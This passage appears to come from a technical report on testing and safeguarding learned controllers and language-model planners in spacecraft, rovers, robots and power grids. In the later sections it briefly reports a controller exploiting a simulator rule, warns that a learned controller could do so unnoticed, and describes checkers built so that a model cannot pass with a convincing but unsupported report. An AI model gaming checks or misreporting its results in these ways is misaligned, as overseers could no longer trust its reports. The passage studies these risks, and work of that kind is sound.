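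Actuator limits can also make a filter impossible to satisfy. Suppose the tank is at 9.6 metres, so the filter permits a rise of 0.2 metres a minute, but a storm is adding 0.3 and the open drain can remove only 0.05. Even with the pump off, the level rises by 0.25 metres a minute, and no available command satisfies the filter. Kiss and colleagues show that a limit on the state and a limit on the actuator may be impossible to satisfy together even when each can be satisfied alone. They derive a condition that engineers can use to rule this out in advance. For the tank, engineers would have to start draining well before the storm, which means holding less water.

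Switching between controllers can cause instability even if each one is stable. Suppose a process has two errors, $x$ and $y$. At every step, controller A turns $(x, y)$ into $(0, 2x)$, and controller B turns it into $(2y, 0)$. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with A, the errors go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, $(4, 0)$, $(0, 8)$ and $(16, 0)$.

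Requiring each controller to stay active for at least two steps solves the problem in this example. Nesti and colleagues let their network resume only when the instability index has fallen to 0.1, so that the backup has time to bring the pendulum close to equilibrium. The pendulum is guaranteed to stay in the recoverable region, but it may never settle, because the network can keep pushing it away from equilibrium and the backup can keep returning it.

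Filters have a related problem called chattering, where small changes near a boundary make the corrections switch rapidly on and off. This wears out valves and breakers, and the disturbances may spread to other loops. Requiring a minimum time between switches, such as the three seconds in Alshiekh's tank example, limits chattering but forces the shield to act earlier.

### Processes with no safe state

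Some equipment can't simply shut down to stay safe. A tank can stop filling and a ground robot can usually brake, but an aircraft has to keep flying and a grid has to keep supplying power. Sha and colleagues included a safety controller in their 1995 design specifically for equipment that has to keep running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground.

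The backup only has to maintain or restore safety, so it doesn't have to match the learned controller's performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. For a learned supervisory controller on a grid, the fallback could be ordinary AGC with conventional dispatch. This costs more to run, but operators understand it well.

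Falling back to conventional control no longer guarantees the limits if operators rely on the learned controller to stay within them. In the microgrid simulation, conventional control alone let the frequency fall to 59.35 hertz after the largest disturbance, so it couldn't guarantee 59.5 hertz as a fallback, however quickly it took over. To restore the guarantee, operators would need more fast reserves, such as a battery or another running generator, and would give up some of the savings the learned controller was meant to provide.

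## Tests of software that generates plans

Backup controllers and filters limit the harm a planner can do, but engineers still need to know how often it will produce a usable plan. The best-documented attempt to find out is the testing of Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999. Remote Agent was the first AI agent to control a NASA spacecraft. Nobody could review a finished plan before the spacecraft began to carry it out, so the testing had to be thorough.

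### How Remote Agent worked

Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands. They sent goals to Remote Agent instead, such as taking navigation pictures for an hour each day and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) describes the modules that turned these goals into commands.

A mission manager selected the goals for the next stretch of the flight and passed them to the planner along with the expected state of the spacecraft. The planner searched for a schedule of activities that met the goals without breaking any rule in its model of the spacecraft. One such rule was that the camera must point at an asteroid while photographing it. When the planner reached a dead end, it undid its most recent choice and tried a different one.

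The executive broke each activity into commands and sent them. A fault-diagnosis module called Livingstone compared the commands with the sensor readings, inferred the state of each component, and suggested repairs. If a repair failed, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft in a safe idle state, and requested a new plan that started from that state.

The design resembles Gat's three layers, with the planner as deliberator, the executive as sequencer and the existing flight software as controller. Programmers wrote much of the executive in a language that Gat developed. The planner typically had one to four hours to produce a plan on a 20-megahertz processor that it shared with the flight software. Slow planning was acceptable because the spacecraft could idle indefinitely without harm.

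*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) distinguishes two ways a planner can fail: it can run out of time without finding a plan, or it can produce a plan that violates the requirements. Debugging cannot rule out the first, because the search can take exponential time and some solvable problems will always exceed the time limit, so tests can only try to show that such problems are rare.

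### Choosing and checking the test cases

The planner had billions of possible inputs. Smith and colleagues described them with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the health of the camera and the duration of a turn. They chose two to ten values for each parameter, relying mostly on a test engineer's intuition about which values might cause trouble. These values can be combined in about 30 billion ways, although some combinations could never occur.

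To keep the number of tests manageable, the team used pairwise selection, which covers every combination of values for any two parameters but not necessarily for three or more. For example, a device with three on/off switches has eight possible settings, but four tests cover all the pairs: one with all three switches off, and one for each of the three settings with exactly two switches on. These tests would miss a bug that appears only when all three switches are on. The reduction grows quickly with the number of parameters, and a few hundred tests can cover all the pairs in a system with 80 parameters.

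Pairwise selection gave 126 cases. Failures were often hard to diagnose because each case differed from the normal mission in many ways at once. The team therefore added 119 cases that each changed a single parameter of a mission known to work. It also added 22 tests of the planner's interfaces. These add up to 267, though Smith and colleagues report 289.

Software that decides whether a test has passed is called a test oracle. For the first kind of failure, the oracle only had to check whether the planner produced a plan in time. For the second kind, the team needed a definition of a correct plan that was independent of the planner's model, since a plan can satisfy a faulty model and still be wrong. They wrote a small set of requirements in formal logic, had spacecraft engineers check English translations of them, and built a program that tested every plan against the formal versions. The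 program also checked whether each plan satisfied the planner's model, which would reveal bugs in the search. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements could still have been incomplete or badly translated.

Preparing, running and analysing the test cases took about six work-weeks for each software release, of which running them took only half a day. Updating and debugging the cases and tools took three weeks, often because someone had changed the planner's inputs without notice. Working out why plans had failed took most of the remaining time.

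| Type of bug | Found by the pairwise and single-change cases | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 32 | 1 |
| Wrong plan | 42 | 9 |
| Interface | 28 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 129 | 64 |

The planned cases found 88% of the bugs in the top two rows but only about half of the rest. The others turned up in interface tests or by chance during development. The single-change cases found 104 bugs, and the pairwise cases added only 25. Smith and colleagues suspect that covering every combination of three values would add even fewer.

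### What the planned tests missed

The 88% is probably too high. According to Nayak and colleagues, the team submitted 22 more change requests for the planner in 1999, after finding problems outside the formal tests. In the vast majority of these cases, the planner worked as designed but couldn't find a plan in time. The table seems to leave these requests out, since it lists only one such bug found by other means. Including them would lower the 88% to roughly 70%.

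Some of the problems arose because the tests allowed for turns of at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour. Others followed a late change to the mission. The probe's operators decided to keep the camera on and run the ion engine for only about 12 hours, so the team replaced a six-day scenario with a two-day one. The shorter schedule had no slack between activities, and the planner had to backtrack much more. Pairwise tests could not reliably catch one of the failures, because it depended on the exact values of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation session and the duration of a turn.

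It was too late to redesign the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on the times when a fault might force the planner to start again. They studied the model by hand and found 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, then ran 88 cases at, near and between those times. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a procedure for that failure. These cases are arguably the best evidence in the campaign, because the team chose them by analysing how the planner's behaviour changes, but they cover only one scenario.

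By this stage the Remote Agent team no longer fixed every bug it found. Any fix produced a planner that hadn't been through the earlier tests, and there was little time to repeat them. A review board rejected 18 of the 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. Often it was safer to keep a known bug and avoid the conditions that triggered it. Engineers can't make that choice for a component that learns online, because it keeps changing after the tests are over.

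### How much a run of passes proves

A coverage measure groups the possible inputs by how they should exercise the software, and counts how many groups the tests have reached. For ordinary programs, testers often count the lines of code that have run. That count is a poor measure of how thoroughly a planner has been tested, because the same few lines of search code can produce very different plans. Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure for planners in 2000. They suggested counting the model constraints that the tests had used, or the goals that had competed for the same resource. They could not objectively assess the planner's reliability without such a measure.

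Statistics can give a bound on the failure rate without any knowledge of the planner's structure, provided that testers draw the cases at random from the conditions the planner will meet in service. If the planner fails with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

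$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 289 passes, $p$ is 1.03%. A planner that produced a new dispatch schedule every five minutes would make about 105,000 plans a year, so it could still fail about 1,000 times a year after passing all 289 random tests.

The Remote Agent tests don't support even that bound. The team deliberately picked extreme values, and the planner failed many of the tests before the team fixed it. Extreme cases are good for finding bugs, but the share of them that a planner passes doesn't measure how often it will fail in normal use.

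Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 random cases without a failure. The team ran ten cases per working day, so this would take 300 working days, but a new version of the software came out every six to eight weeks.

### The deadlock in space

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes work by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, a separate group at NASA. In 1997, they applied a model checker called SPIN to the part of the executive that managed locks, which stop one task from switching the camera on while another is switching it off. They took about 12 work-weeks to turn 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. SPIN could then explore every state of the model, up to 200,000 of them, in 20 seconds or less.

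It found five errors. One was a harmless inefficiency, and the other four were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks running at the same time happen to interleave in a particular order. In one of them, a monitoring task checks whether anything has changed and, if not, sleeps until something does. If the change comes between the check and the sleep, the task misses it. The remedy is to make the check and the sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

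Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. The planner's search soon diverged from the rehearsals, which worried the team until they found that the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid targets. The plan was still correct. About 20 hours into the experiment, the engineers noticed that the ion engine hadn't shut down on schedule. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

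The cause was an error of the same kind that SPIN had found two years earlier, but in a part of the executive that programmers wrote after the first analysis had ended. More than 300 hours of system-level testing hadn't revealed it. Ordinary tests don't control the order in which tasks interleave, so they can run thousands of times without reaching an order that triggers the error. A model checker tries every order, but only for the code in its model. Havelund and colleagues had also simplified that code by hand, without proving that the simplification preserved every error, so finding no errors in the model would not have proved the real program correct.

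The group then challenged itself to find the error without knowing where it was. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code on a Friday, and others modelled it over the weekend. By Sunday morning the model checker had reproduced the deadlock. The search was easier because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and recognised the pattern from 1997. Still, the exercise shows that applying a model checker to one doubtful piece of code can take days instead of months.

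The probe's managers declined to install a repair because it had not been tested enough. They approved a new six-hour scenario with the bug still in place, and it ran that Friday. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain in *Remote Agent Experiment* that this time a message about the state of the ion engine was lost, which made the software's estimate of that state wrong. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have corrected the estimate, but the team had left this out of the experiment. The error was harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives.

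The planner showed no faults in flight, but this is weak evidence that it was reliable, because the scenarios required only a few plans. The two problems arose in the software that carried out the plans and in the messages used to estimate the state, so testing the planner alone could not have found either.

### Language models as planners

Remote Agent's planner could produce only plans that obeyed its model, as long as the search worked correctly. A language model has no such built-in restriction and can write a sensible-looking plan that breaks a rule in its instructions, so its safety depends much more on whatever checks the plan afterwards.

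NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used such checks for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars in December 2025. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, used orbital images and slope data to plan a route as a series of waypoints. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The rover then drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later.

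According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the rover's drivers made minor changes to Claude's route after reviewing it, although JPL describes the route as created without input from human planners. In one narrow corridor, the drivers had pictures from the ground that Claude hadn't seen, which showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. A check is most useful when it draws on information the planner didn't have. A simulation built from the orbital images Claude used could have repeated its mistake.

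Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%, by the formula above. Both were also successes of the whole system, including the simulation, the drivers and the rover's own ability to steer around obstacles between waypoints. The engineers expect the model to halve the time they spend planning routes, and it could do so without being right every time.

Simulated robots allow many more trials. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice runs per task and may keep the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes. Judging whether an attempt succeeded is usually simple because the simulator records where every object ended up.

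In Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the best of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All the models walked the robot to its goal every time without moving a package, but they got a total of five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Astra passed every attempt at four tasks, including the walking task, though ten passes on a task are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. In an additional test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once despite being told that it was fragile.

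A separate controller kept the robot balanced throughout, so the language models acted as supervisors. This division seems to matter a good deal. In tests Anthropic reported in July 2026, language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller.

Newer models are better at direct control. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, specifying exact positions for a robot's gripper. But the model had to pause for seconds between movements, which is too slow for most robotics tasks. This is a recent example of a planner failing to produce a plan in time. On a power grid, a controller that paused for several seconds would be acceptable for economic dispatch, awkward for automatic generation control and useless as a governor.

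The software between the model and the robot can change the result as much as a better model might. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new tools that let it send several commands without waiting for another response from the model, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its tools, so engineers who change the tools need to test again.

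Long plans are much harder than short ones. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report in Kiến Thức, describes a November 2026 benchmark, Robots' Last Exam. The best model completed 46 of 80 single tasks that started from a prepared state. But none of the nine models that controlled a simulated robot body through 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café, finished any of them. If every step succeeded 57.5% of the time, like the single tasks, and the steps were independent, a five-step job would succeed only 6% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because an early mistake can make later steps impossible.

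Coverage also remains a problem. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Specialised robot models did the opposite. A couple more precision tasks could have changed the winner, so the average score depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the models.

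### Checking plans for a power grid

For grid planning, the oracle can be a conventional simulator. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model data about a grid, a set of simulation tools and a limited number of validation runs. The model must find the most dangerous combinations of equipment failures, propose permitted remedies and submit a report with evidence. A hidden program then runs its own calculations to check whether the results are physically valid, so a model can't score well just by writing a convincing report.

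Mylonas and colleagues find that models differ both in whether they identify the worst failures and in how they carry out the task. For example, some waste validation runs on a case they have already checked, or do not formally submit an answer. A control room would care about both kinds of difference, since an operator cannot use a correct plan that never arrives. The benchmark covers only steady-state studies, which examine the grid after it has settled, so a plan could pass and still cause instability during the transition.

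Restricting the form of plans can also make them easier to check. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) concerns the shutdowns that utilities use to prevent power lines from starting wildfires. A language model proposes which additional lines to open, in a fixed format that existing grid-analysis tools can read and check. The model was trained in part to imitate the solutions of a conventional optimiser, which uses a linear approximation that ignores voltage levels. Even a plan that matches the optimiser's solution exactly therefore still needs a check against a fuller model of the grid.

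When a checker of this kind rejects a wrong plan, the system is left without a plan. Suppose a model's plans are acceptable 90% of the time and the checker catches every bad one. If attempts were independent, three in a row would fail only once in 1,000 cases. But a model that misunderstands a situation is likely to misunderstand it again on the next attempt, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten. The system needs a fallback for when every attempt fails, and repeated attempts have to fit within the deadline.

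*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) goes further by making a language model the central decision-maker in studies of whether a new plant or customer can safely connect to the grid. The model chooses among eleven tools, and separate software ties each decision to the simulators' numerical output to guard against invented figures. This use is relatively low-risk because engineers can review the result before anyone builds anything.

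Grid-Mind also extracts lessons from its failures and adds them to the model's instructions, which Shamseldein reports makes it steadily more accurate. This is a kind of online learning, even though the network's weights stay frozen. A lesson from one study can change the plan in the next, so earlier test results come from a slightly different planner. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem in its benchmark by starting every scored attempt from a fresh copy of the same notes. Engineers could avoid it in service by freezing the lessons along with the weights.

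## Simulation experiments with learned controllers

A learned controller makes many mistakes while it trains, and on a real grid or aircraft some of them would be disastrous. Researchers therefore do most of this work in simulation, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. They can also test two controllers on exactly the same fault, which operators of a real plant can rarely do. In some of these experiments learning made a loop unstable, and in others it stabilised a grid that a conventional local controller could not.

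### Learning from self-made data

Yao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing sample efficiency in reinforcement-learning-based flow control*, trained a controller to reduce the drag on a square cylinder in a steady stream. Vortices shed alternately from the top and bottom of the cylinder add drag. Two small jets on the cylinder can weaken the vortices by blowing or sucking at the right moment. A neural network sets the jets using readings from four velocity sensors behind the cylinder.

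A detailed simulation of the flow is slow, so the researchers fitted a much faster model to its output and used it to optimise the controller. They ran the new controller in the detailed simulation, added the data to the training set, refitted the fast model and optimised again. By the third round, or episode, the best controller had cut drag by 7.2%. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used no such model needed 79 episodes to reach a 2.3% reduction and then got worse. Another never found a useful controller.

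In some runs, a poor controller made the simulated flow fluctuate violently, and training the surrogate model on that flow made it less accurate on all the data. The next controller, optimised on the less accurate model, was even worse. With one version of the surrogate model, performance declined through the last five episodes.

The large swings did harm here, presumably because the low-compute model was too simple to describe both the violent and the ordinary flow at once. This is nearly the reverse of bursting, where large swings end the trouble by finally supplying informative data.

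A simple proportional controller suppressed the vortices in this flow better at higher gains and still worked at a gain of 80, but at 85 it made the flow diverge. An optimiser that tries to reduce drag will therefore tend to move towards the stability limit, and a small error in the model can push it past that limit.

To remedy this, the researchers class any run that cuts drag by less than 5%, roughly what the proportional controller achieves, as dangerous. They replace its data in the training set with recent data from good runs and restart the optimisation from the last controller that gave stable results. They also penalise a new controller if its outputs, over a grid of possible sensor readings, resemble those of any earlier dangerous controller.

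With the version that had declined, the remedy stopped the decline but didn't improve the best result, because the original procedure had found its best controller before the decline began. With the other version, problems appeared only when the researchers raised the number of optimisation steps per episode from 50 to 100. At 100 steps, the largest drag reduction was 7.2% with the remedy and 6.3% without it. The original procedure had also reached 7.2% with 50 steps, so the remedy's main benefit seems to be that the result depends less on well-chosen settings.

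The tests used a smooth two-dimensional flow with no sensor noise. The remedy also requires running a controller to find out whether it is dangerous, which is harmless in a simulation that can be restarted. A similar loop could arise in a plant whenever engineers retrain a component on records that its predecessor helped to produce. Excluding records from days when the plant ran badly would protect the model, but it would also remove most of the information about emergencies.

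### Searching for rare conditions

Average performance can hide severe failures in unusual conditions. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) looked for such failures in three computer network controllers that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Sage decides how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to servers. None of the three kept learning during the tests.

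The obvious approach is to search for conditions in which the controller earns a low reward. But the search would soon find a network outage, in which no data gets through and every controller does equally badly. That reveals nothing about the controller. Hè and colleagues search for high regret instead, which is the difference between what was achievable and what the controller achieved:

$$R(e) = J(\pi_e^*;\, e) - J(\pi;\, e)$$

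Here $e$ is a sequence of network conditions, $J$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the learned controller and $\pi_e^*$ is the best controller for those conditions. In an outage both controllers earn little reward, so the regret is close to zero. In one scenario, by contrast, a fast link occasionally lost packets, and Sage overreacted and sent 94% less data than BBR, a conventional controller, sent on the same link.

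Nobody can calculate the best possible controller for every scenario, so the researchers run several conventional ones under identical conditions and use the best result. The true optimum is at least as good, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the learned controller's regret. A second reinforcement learning program chooses the conditions step by step and earns a reward for producing a large gap. The conditions must stay within realistic limits, such as a maximum packet loss rate.

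In the scenarios this search found, Sage performed 63.8% worse on average than the best conventional controller, compared with 1.7% worse in normal conditions. Random testing did fairly well on Sage, finding a gap of about 40%. The search had a much larger advantage on Park, where the best rival method found a gap only about a sixth as large.

In one scenario where Park failed, a few large jobs arrived, followed by many small ones, and Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast servers stood idle. In normal conditions, it sent 5.6% of all jobs to Server 1, one of the slow machines, but in the scenarios from the search it sent 76.3% there.

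The researchers also used these comparisons to correct the learned controllers. Where a conventional controller succeeded and the learned one failed, they compared the two controllers' decisions and extracted rules of the form "if these readings are above or below these thresholds, back off (or push harder)". During operation, the rules adjust the learned controller's action by a limited amount, or not at all if no rule applies. The first set of rules closed 79–85% of the gap for the three controllers. The researchers then searched again with the rules in place and derived a new set. After three rounds, Sage's gap was down to 3.8%.

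Retraining the controllers on the bad scenarios worked less well than the rules. Retraining changes weights that affect behaviour in all conditions, and it made Sage's gap in normal conditions up to 15 times larger. The rules slightly reduced that gap.

The search could still find the remaining 3.8%, but this is only a lower bound, so worse cases may exist. Hè and colleagues prove that their result is close to the true worst case if the search and one of the conventional controllers are both nearly optimal, but these conditions are hard to check in practice. The rules are therefore weaker than a shield, which is backed by a proof. They need no formal model of the process, but they do need a conventional controller that succeeds where the learned one fails. On a grid, automatic generation control with ordinary dispatch might serve.

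### Many operators on one grid

In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at RAND (2025) used a game with two kinds of player to study what could happen as more operators on a grid adopt AI. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, choose how much to consume. Each player's payoff is its own profit minus a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply and total demand, so one player's bad decision lowers everyone's payoff.

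The players take turns in random order. The player whose turn it is chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where $u$ is the payoff and $T$ determines how strongly the player favours better actions. If one action pays 10 and the only other pays 8, a player with $T = 1$ picks the worse one 12% of the time, and a player with $T = 3$ picks it 0.2% of the time. Communication failures also prevent some players, chosen at random, from changing anything on a given turn.

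Tapia and colleagues gave some players one AI capability at a time:

- more frequent turns
- half the risk of losing communication
- a higher $T$, and so fewer poor choices
- a wider range of options, so that players with AI could consider every possible action while the others could consider only actions close to their current one

The number of AI players of each kind increased in steps from one to twelve, with 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each combination. The baseline was a 2020 model by Wang and colleagues in which all players are alike.

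With any of the first three capabilities, the grid settled at a stable level of total welfare however many players had AI. With the wider range of options and only a few AI players, welfare rose close to its maximum and stayed there. With more AI players, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs later fell to a much worse equilibrium. The reported welfare in that equilibrium is about 300 times further below zero than the average final value with only a few AI players.

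The falls began with rare mistakes. A player that can consider every action will occasionally choose a very bad one, such as a huge jump in output. The next player may be unable to compensate, because its limits are too tight or it is the wrong kind of player, and it may also make a mistake of its own. If an AI player made such a jump once in 1,000 turns on average (an invented rate), the chance of at least one jump in 1,000 turns would be 63% with AI in every player and 22% with AI in a quarter of them.

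Players without AI made only small mistakes, which others could easily correct, and they slowed both gains and losses. Restricting all players to nearby actions kept the grid stable, but welfare ended about 65 times further below zero than with a few unrestricted players. The best results came when a minority could make large improvements and the majority moved cautiously.

Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI can cause the harm only if its possible actions are unconstrained, a significant share of operators use it, and clearly inefficient decisions have some chance of occurring. Limiting how far an operator may move in one step would remove the first condition, much as a safety filter does for a single controller.

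The researchers warn that they tested only one algorithm and that others might behave differently. Also, nothing in the game learns, since "AI" here means a wider choice of actions under a fixed formula. The game has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. The researchers also couldn't fully reproduce the 2020 model. Their version had a second, much better equilibrium that the original results lacked, and the main finding is about falling out of that equilibrium. The study is best read as an example of how early success with a few adopters could fail to carry over to many.

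### Faults that were absent from training

In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearest successes. They simulated a standard test grid with 39 nodes and ten generators, each paired with a fast battery. After a short circuit, some generators speed up relative to others, and the grid becomes unstable if the differences grow too large. Ten small neural networks, one at each generator, control the batteries to damp these differences.

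Each network receives its own generator's frequency and angle, its own last command, and the frequencies of the two generators with the strongest electrical connection to its own. The networks first imitate a simple local controller, then learn by trial and error, with a reward for settling the grid quickly. The learning is federated, meaning the networks train separately but periodically average their weights. Every 100 episodes, each network takes a copy of the average and trains for another 20 episodes to suit its own generator. In service, the networks' weights stay fixed and they need no central coordinator.

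The test used eight fault locations, three of them absent from training, and cleared each fault after 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 seconds, which makes 24 trials:

| Controller | Trials stabilised | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple local controller | 0 of 24 | – |
| Central controller with full information | 24 of 24 | 43.24 s |
| Learned local controllers | 24 of 24 | 11.95 s |

The learned controllers used 7 to 14 times less power than the central controller. They took 7 to 12 seconds on average on the three new faults, compared with 31 seconds on the slowest fault from training. Earlier controllers from the same group had imitated a central controller accurately but often failed on new faults, so rewarding stability directly seems to have helped.

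However, the eight new faults were all of a familiar kind, short circuits on the same grid followed by the loss of one line. The definition of success was also fairly loose. A trial counted as stabilised once every generator stayed within 1% of nominal frequency (0.6 hertz on a 60-hertz grid) for 0.2 seconds. The list of strongly connected neighbours depends on which line has just tripped, and a simulation can supply that information instantly and correctly.

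Al-Refai and colleagues leave corrupted measurements, communication delays and lost messages to future work. They also haven't yet tested the method with each part removed in turn, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from federated learning and how much from the neighbours' frequencies.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

The longest series of public tests is Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN. RTE, the French transmission operator, launched it in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning for grids, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). RTE hoped the technique would relieve congestion by finding cheap remedies that human operators overlook.

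Many of these remedies involve switching, which means changing how a substation connects its lines so that power takes other routes. Switching usually costs much less than paying generators to change their output. In the competition, a line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, and the failure may spread until the grid collapses. The controller's main task is to keep the grid running to the end of each scenario.

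The first round used a grid with 14 nodes. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes the move to a realistically sized grid in 2020, with separate tracks for robustness and adaptability. The small grid is still useful for comparing methods. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested eight approaches on it, with scenarios of 8,064 steps:

| Controller | Average share of steps survived |
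|---|---|
| Basic deep Q-network | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| PPO, adjusting generators | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching connections | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, with staged training | 51.2% |
| Improved PPO with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search, simpler reward | 98.4% |

Deep Q-networks and PPO are standard reinforcement learning methods that choose an action from the current readings without searching ahead. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed for board games, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves.

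The top two rows show that the basic learned network brought the grid down about ten times sooner than doing nothing. The best controller was rewarded only for keeping the grid running. More elaborate rewards, which also accounted for factors such as energy losses, gave worse results. The best controller also relied on hand-written rules, including one that left the grid alone until a line reached 98% of its limit. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning isn't sufficient. Their figures are for the best point in each training run, so an average over training would be lower.

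The latest round, the AI4RealNet challenge of 2026, used a grid with 118 nodes and an opponent that disconnects lines without warning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned decision rule that completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios and finished among the top five. The controller uses conventional optimisation to list promising actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each, and picks the one with the best predicted result.

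After seven years, learned controllers are competitive but not clearly ahead. Zetto and colleagues list an AlphaZero-style winner in 2022 and PPO-based winners in 2023, but note that expert systems without reinforcement learning have repeatedly finished in the top three. Most of this work gives one controller charge of the whole grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which several learners share control, which is closer to RAND's game.

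### Corrupted sensor readings

In most of these experiments the controller receives accurate measurements. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) instead made the readings noisy, late, biased or frozen in a simulation where a controller had to hold one quantity at a target. The learned component adjusted the settings of a conventional controller within fixed bounds rather than acting on the process directly, an arrangement much like the adaptive controllers of the 1960s.

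The choice of reward made a large difference to the controllers' resilience. The most resilient controllers were rewarded only when a quantity modelled on a Lyapunov function fell. Controllers rewarded for a smaller error, or for progress since the last step, trained faster but coped less well with bad readings. Training with the Lyapunov-like reward doesn't prove stability, and the researchers leave such guarantees to future work.

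The ranking needs some caution, because one of the measures of resilience gives a score of zero to a controller that returns to exactly its earlier accuracy. The measure equals 1 minus the ratio of the error after the disturbance to the error before it, with negative values set to zero. The process also has only a single state, so the results are weak evidence about a grid where thousands of readings feed one state estimate.

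### Errors that the simulator and the controller share

In simulation, a controller may succeed by exploiting a rule that the real process doesn't follow. In the AI4RealNet challenge, the simulated opponent cancels an attack on a region if any of the lines it could attack there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore keep one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid can spare it. They acknowledge that this tactic depends on the competition's rules. On a real grid, disconnecting a line wouldn't prevent a storm from damaging others, and it would leave the grid with one line fewer when the storm arrived. These researchers exploited the rule deliberately, but a reinforcement learning controller could learn to exploit a similar rule without anyone noticing.

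An error shared by the controller and the competition's simulator is harder to detect. The same controller chooses its actions by simulating them with much the same power-flow equations and overload rules that the competition uses to judge the outcome. If those equations are inaccurate for some real grid, the predicted and judged outcomes will be wrong in the same way, and the error won't affect the score. The competition's simulator also computes only settled flows, so, like PowerAgentBench-SS, it would miss an instability during the transition.

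A second, more accurate simulator can reveal some of these errors. For another flow problem, Yao and colleagues designed three controllers on a fitted linear model and required each one to be stable on that model. Two of them were unstable in the detailed simulation. But the researchers had fitted the linear model to output from the detailed simulation, so this check could reveal only errors that came from the simplification, not those from effects that the detailed simulation also leaves out.

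In the delayed loop from the theory of stability, an error in the simulated delay can hide an unstable controller. Suppose the simulator has a delay of one step, but the real equipment has a delay of two. A gain of 0.8 is stable in the simulator, so the controller passes every simulated test, however many engineers run. On the equipment the same gain is unstable, and the first disturbance starts a growing oscillation. Engineers could find this error in simulation by varying the delay from run to run, but only if they already suspected that the delay might be wrong.

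## Learned controllers on real equipment

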